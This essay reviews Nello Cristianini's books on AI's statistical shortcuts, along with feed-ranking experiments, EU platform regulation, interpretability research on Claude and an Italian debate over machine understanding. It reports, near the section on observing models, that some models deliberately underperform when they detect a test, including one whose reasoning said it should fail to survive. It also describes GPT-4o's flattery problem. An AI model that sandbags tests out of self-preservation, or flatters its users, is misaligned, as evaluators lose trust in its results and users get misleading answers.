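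*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, gives another reason why removing a ranking may do little. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine, but those who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. This is fairly direct evidence that a feed can change its users' later choices, although neither switch measurably affected their hostility towards the other party.

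Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did change that hostility by altering the feed more selectively. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, they used a browser extension to show some X users more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and others fewer. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. None of these experiments tested for addiction, the more serious of the two changes that Burr and colleagues feared.

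### Asking people instead

As a remedy, Cristianini proposes that systems in some domains should learn only from "explicit, direct and voluntary communications" from the user. He has in mind services where people suspect filter bubbles or behavioural addiction. He also suggests the law might have to ban the deliberate use of psychological signals to predict how someone will react to a proposal. He accepts that services could become less convenient, since users often don't know what information they need and resist giving feedback.

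Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of roughly this kind. They ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The result might differ with more than 20 tweets to choose from, but it counts against Cristianini's recommendation of explicit feedback, which he makes partly as a cure for filter bubbles.

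Users' ratings raise a further difficulty, because they can favour agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this had helped to weaken the main signal limiting flattery. It had made other changes at the same time, so the ratings were only part of the cause.

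A thumbs-up is explicit, direct and voluntary, so it would satisfy Cristianini's rule. But it records only how an answer struck someone at the time. A person whose weak business plan has just been lavishly praised may click thumbs-up and discover the plan's flaws months later. In the example of the two videos, asking viewers whether they were satisfied would have corrected the ranking, but satisfaction is itself a proxy for whatever good the video did them.

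The rule has a firmer basis in Cristianini's wider distinction between explicit information, such as a written rule, and implicit information, such as a pattern spread across millions of parameters. He treats this as a spectrum that applies to every part of an AI system, including how it represents knowledge, where its training data came from, which biases the data contains and whether users have consented. He also wants platforms to make clear that a recommender system is present, so that people can decide which of their actions are messages to other users and which are instructions to the software. Someone who "likes" a photograph of a friend's baby may only want to congratulate the friend, but the system may count the click as a request for more baby photographs. Explicit feedback would end this confusion and give people control over what they disclose, even when their answers are a poor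 guide to their long-term interests.

### The law on feeds

Since August 2023 the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Users still have to find and select this option, whereas Cristianini wanted companies to obtain an explicit opt-in before gathering information about preferences. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to stop its apps from reverting to the profiled feed. But a feed without profiling doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's stated wishes, since it may only show the newest posts.

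In 2026 the European Commission sought almost exactly the remedy Cristianini had proposed seven years earlier. It issued preliminary findings against the addictive design of TikTok in February and of Instagram and Facebook in July, then another on 6 November against TikTok's "For You" feed. Officials described the November finding as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as viewing time.

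The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because the harm they alleged came from repetition. They also found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while, so saying what they don't want gives users little control if the algorithm continues to favour engagement. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of TikTok's annual revenue.

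The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. According to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), it would also prohibit designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. The word "solely" leaves platforms considerable room, since a company might comply by adding an occasional survey while still giving most weight to viewing time. Dittmer wants a stronger rule that would make feeds use expressly stated preferences by default for users of all ages.

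In the United States, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for damaging the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, and both companies appealed in July 2026. The verdict does not show that learning from clicks caused her addiction. But if it survives the appeal, the companies will have to pay for harm that users previously bore themselves.

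## From the chapter to The Shortcut and the later books

When Cristianini wrote his chapter in 2019, feeds and search engines were the AI most people used. The chapter discusses word embeddings but not large language models, which compose text one word at a time. These became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Just over three months later, Cristianini published *The Shortcut* (2023), a book for general readers, and by 2026 he had written three more. Over the series, his attention moves from what researchers avoided having to understand to what the machines might understand.

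### What the book keeps and adds

The bibliography of *The Shortcut* lists the 2021 chapter among the sources for the book's second chapter, also called "The Shortcut". The book presents the three shortcuts in the same order and repeats the claim that AI's problems share a single origin. Its last chapter, "Regulating, Not Unplugging", repeats the call to limit AI rather than abandon it. Cristianini explained that chapter's title in an interview with Schiaffonati (2023). He said that going back would be impossible because society has already dismantled part of what AI replaced, and irresponsible because people would lose medical applications and free translation. He added that licences and inspections should not be taboo, a tougher proposal than the 2021 chapter's certificates for data.

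The phrase "ethical debt" is far less prominent in the book. It does not appear in the chapter titles, the publisher's summary, or the article and two interviews in which Cristianini presented the book to the public. He still expects the methods that made AI work to be hard to correct. Dropping the comparison with borrowing is no great loss, because it never fitted harm to outsiders well.

The main addition is a definition of intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal in new situations that have no ready-made solution. Cristianini's example is a hen that has to cross a road to escape a fox. The definition doesn't require consciousness or emotions, so YouTube's recommender system counts as intelligent because it soon learns how to get a new user to click. According to Fontanin's *L’algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio* (2024), a study of Cristianini's first two books on the subject, he draws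 on the engineer James Albus. In 1991 Albus defined intelligence as acting appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate actions are those that raise the chance of success.

The definition makes the first shortcut look less like a compromise. A program that translates well by correlation succeeds if the goal of AI is to produce effective behaviour, though it would fail if the goal were to explain language. A critic could reply that this settles by definition a question that AI's pioneers wanted to investigate.

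An agent that pursues its goal well can do harm without malfunctioning. In *Unintended Behaviour*, the book's fifth chapter, Cristianini takes up a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener compared such machines to a talisman that grants wishes in a "literal minded" way in an old horror story, "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A recommender system that maximises clicks is a milder case. Wiener's warning also applies beyond the third shortcut, because a company that stopped learning from clicks and wrote its goal down in full could still write down the wrong one.

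The book also gives users a new role. In the chapter, they supply data and suffer the consequences. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), Cristianini describes a "social machine", in which intelligent behaviour emerges from billions of people interacting with an online system, so the users are part of the machine. For example, a shop's "people who bought this also bought" feature turns thousands of separate purchases into recommendations, although no employee chooses the pairs of products and no customer means to recommend anything.

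This does not fit easily with a comparison he made later the same year. He told Schiaffonati that people could think of YouTube as an "alien" agent, separate from them and with its own goals, like the snails in a garden, but gardeners are not parts of a snail. The two descriptions can both be true if the agent is the whole system, which tries to maximise clicks even though no individual user does. But a company chose that goal and can change it, which readers may forget if they think of the platform as a creature.

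### The argument applied to ChatGPT

Cristianini extended the argument to ChatGPT in *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (May 2023). He credits the first shortcut mainly to Frederick Jelinek of IBM, whose statistical language models he calls the ancestors of all GPTs. Jelinek is also remembered for joking, "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up". Cristianini traces the shortcut to Jelinek's work on translation, but Fontanin notes that Jelinek had joined IBM's speech recognition group in 1972.

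A statistical language model estimates how likely each word is to come next. In a simple version, the estimate for a word *w* after the words *u* and *v* is

P(*w* | *u*, *v*) = count(*u v w*) / count(*u v*).

If a collection of text contains "capital of" 1,000 times and "capital of France" 50 times, the model gives "France" a probability of 0.05 after "capital of", without needing a definition of "capital". ChatGPT also predicts the next word, but it uses a neural network to calculate the probabilities from the whole conversation instead of looking up the last two words. The embeddings in Cristianini's 2018 study gave "light" one fixed list of numbers, whereas a large language model recalculates the list from the surrounding words, so the numbers can differ between the light of a lamp and a light meal.

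The second shortcut applies to ChatGPT, because much of its training text came from the web. The third fits less well, because the basic training needs no clicks. The next word in each document already serves as the right answer. In the article, Cristianini illustrates the third shortcut with a social media feed. In 2022 a British coroner partly blamed an algorithm for the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, because it had shown her harmful material that she had not asked for. ChatGPT therefore depended mainly on the first two shortcuts, which supports the view that each harm needs tracing to its own cause.

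The second shortcut soon drew a legal objection in Italy, where the privacy authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The authority said that OpenAI had gathered personal data from the web without a legal basis and that the chatbot's answers contained errors. Cristianini thought this could have become a serious challenge to the entire approach, but OpenAI added disclaimers and changed its terms, and the service returned about a month later. He suggested that the outcome might be a preview of later struggles over regulation.

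The episode supports his forecast that repair would be difficult. The authority obtained better notices and left the method unchanged, as one would expect if correcting the method might mean losing the service. But the episode is weak evidence that no other method was possible, because the authority never required OpenAI to look for one.

### From *Machina sapiens* to *Forma mentis*

A recommender system can sell a book without understanding its plot, so *The Shortcut* could largely set aside the question of understanding. ChatGPT made that harder. In *Machina sapiens* (2024), Cristianini admits that he doesn't know how ChatGPT and similar systems work, and that nobody does yet. Fontanin cites the book's example of a program that must predict the next word at the end of a detective story, when that word is the murderer's name. If it predicts correctly, has it understood the plot? Predicting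 the next word is still the task Jelinek set, but success now seems to require something that readers do by following the evidence.

In *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman"), Cristianini (2025) moves on to whether machines can surpass people, and whether people could then understand the results. He had already told Schiaffonati that no intelligence could work for every problem in every environment. By "superhuman" he therefore means better than people at particular tasks, as chess programs have long been.

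The fourth book, *Forma mentis* (2026), is about researchers who try to find out what happens inside the models. Donghi (2026), in *Verso un'etologia dell'IA*, reports that the book begins with the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at the level of the top 11 per cent of contestants. One problem used an invented term, calling a line "sunny" if it was not parallel to any of three given lines. The systems had to learn a new concept and use it correctly in a proof, and nobody knew how they did it. The result also makes Cristianini's 2023 view that recommender systems represent AI better than programs that prove theorems look dated, since systems built on the statistical approach were proving theorems two years later.

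A correct proof is evidence of ability but says little about how the model works. For that, Cristianini uses a much simpler task, in which Anthropic's model Claude has to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude answers "Austin", and *Forma mentis* describes two steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates a group of artificial neurons that represents Texas.
2. The Texas group and the representation of "capital of" together activate a group that represents Austin.

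To test this account, researchers suppressed the Texas neurons and activated those for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento". When they activated the neurons for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". If Claude had only memorised that Austin goes with Dallas, changing its representation of the state should not have produced another state's capital. A table of counts like the one above would not produce "Austin" even for the original prompt, because the prompt's last two words are "Dallas is", which writers seldom follow with "Austin".

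Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment in a March 2025 paper. Claude's calculations are very hard to read directly, so they trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model and traced how that network's units influenced one another. The trace gave them only a hypothesis, since the stand-in might work differently from Claude. They tested it by making the changes in Claude itself and checking whether its answers changed as predicted.

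Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of the calculation. In the Dallas case, they found a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas, so Claude's answer seems to combine an ordinary association with a short chain of reasoning.

*Forma mentis* includes other evidence that models form concepts. Systems trained on simple sequences can build an internal map of a game board without being given a picture of it. In Claude, a single group of neurons can respond to the same idea in an English text, a French text or an image. Cristianini concludes that such neurons respond to the meaning of the input rather than its form.

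### How far this revises the chapter

In the chapter, Cristianini held that a computer could perform tasks such as translation or recommendation without explicitly representing or understanding the content. This is still true of Claude in the strict sense that no programmer wrote into its code that Dallas is in Texas. But the Dallas experiment is good evidence that something inside a large language model does correspond to the content, although a reader of the chapter could easily conclude that nothing inside a data-driven system does.

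The researchers did without a theory, but the network still acquired a partial model of its own, which they now have to find. A network trained to predict billions of sentences about cities and states may predict them better if it forms some representation of states, and training then favours that representation.

This changes the outlook for opacity more than it changes the history. In the chapter, relying on correlations means doing without reasons. If a system contains concepts that people can identify and alter, they may be able to recover some reasons afterwards, though for now slowly and in a minority of cases. Cristianini once described a field that succeeded by giving up on understanding, and he now calls for a new science to regain it. He compares this science to ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and thinks researchers should observe intelligent systems as a whole as well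 as examine their parts.

*Forma mentis* also gives a reason not to rely on observation alone. Some models act differently when they detect a test, and may even perform badly on purpose. In an example Donghi repeats from OpenAI research, a model's written reasoning included the statement that it should fail deliberately in order to survive. A caged animal may also behave unnaturally, but it cannot work out which result the experimenter hopes for.

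### The Italian dispute over understanding

In the month that Italian newspapers were discussing *Forma mentis*, two professors in Rome were promoting a much more cautious view. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University, and Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at Tor Vergata, presented an open letter on AI at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026) summarises their position that generative systems are mathematical and statistical models that produce plausible answers, but do not understand in the human sense and have no built-in way to check whether an answer is true. They do not deny that the technology is useful, but they want people to stop treating fluency as a sign of knowledge.

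According to the letter, the models are also very good at reorganising information already in their data, but they do not build models of the world the way people do. The Dallas experiment does not refute this, because Claude could have learned both steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as associations between words. A defender of the letter can call the result a combination of learned patterns. Cristianini does not claim what the letter denies, either. He sets consciousness aside and asks readers to get used to intelligences that are neither parrots nor people.

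They differ over how much the statistical description explains. In a *la Repubblica* article on 12 May, which Attardi (2026) circulated as a different point of view, Cristianini wrote that these systems are usually explained as learning correlations and predicting the next word. He had offered a similar explanation in 2023, remarking that a phone's auto-complete can guess the next word without understanding the user's goals, but by 2026 he was looking for the concepts behind such guesses.

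The computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi (2026), in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, rejected the letter's terms. He argued that nobody knows what "understanding in the human sense" is, so it means little to say that a machine lacks it, and that what matters is whether the machine can do the tasks people give it. This is too quick, because the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had proposed a usable definition in 2020, in which understanding means connecting language to something outside language. They concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn that connection. By their definition the Texas neurons prove little, because they may connect words only to other words. Neurons that respond to both a phrase and a picture are better evidence, although a picture still falls short of experience of the thing.

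Attardi had a stronger case against the claim that models only reorganise what is in their data. He pointed to their proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems, and to the computer scientist Donald Knuth's account of how Claude solved a problem through repeated exploration. Anyone who calls a new proof a reorganisation of old information would have to say the same of much of human mathematics.

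Guido Vetere raised another objection when De Martin (2026), in *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*, shared the letter on a mailing list about the internet and society. Vetere replied that products such as Claude and ChatGPT are no longer just predictors of the next word. He argued that they run in loops and use outside tools, so critics need to reconsider whether these products lack access to the world and any means of verification. He added that people, too, know the earth is not flat mainly because others have told them. Nardelli answered a similar point from Attardi by saying that a textual description may be enough in mathematics, but that claims in the rest of science must ultimately be tested against reality. Tools weaken Nardelli's objection in practice, since a model that runs a program or reads a measurement can discover that it was wrong, although having tools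 does not guarantee that it will check.

Giacomo Tesio, a more radical critic, described language models as compressed archives from which a prompt retrieves approximate pieces of text. The Dallas experiment counts against a simple version of this view, because the training text would not normally follow a question about Dallas with "Sacramento". Tesio's better argument is that researchers who study a network's activity can learn how it computed an output but never why it produced that output. He compared this to the temperature of a gas, which measures the motion of its atoms but is not what that motion means. But an accurate account of the "how" would still help a rejected borrower a great deal, because it could reveal whether her income or her postcode decided the result without anyone first having to settle whether the system understood money.
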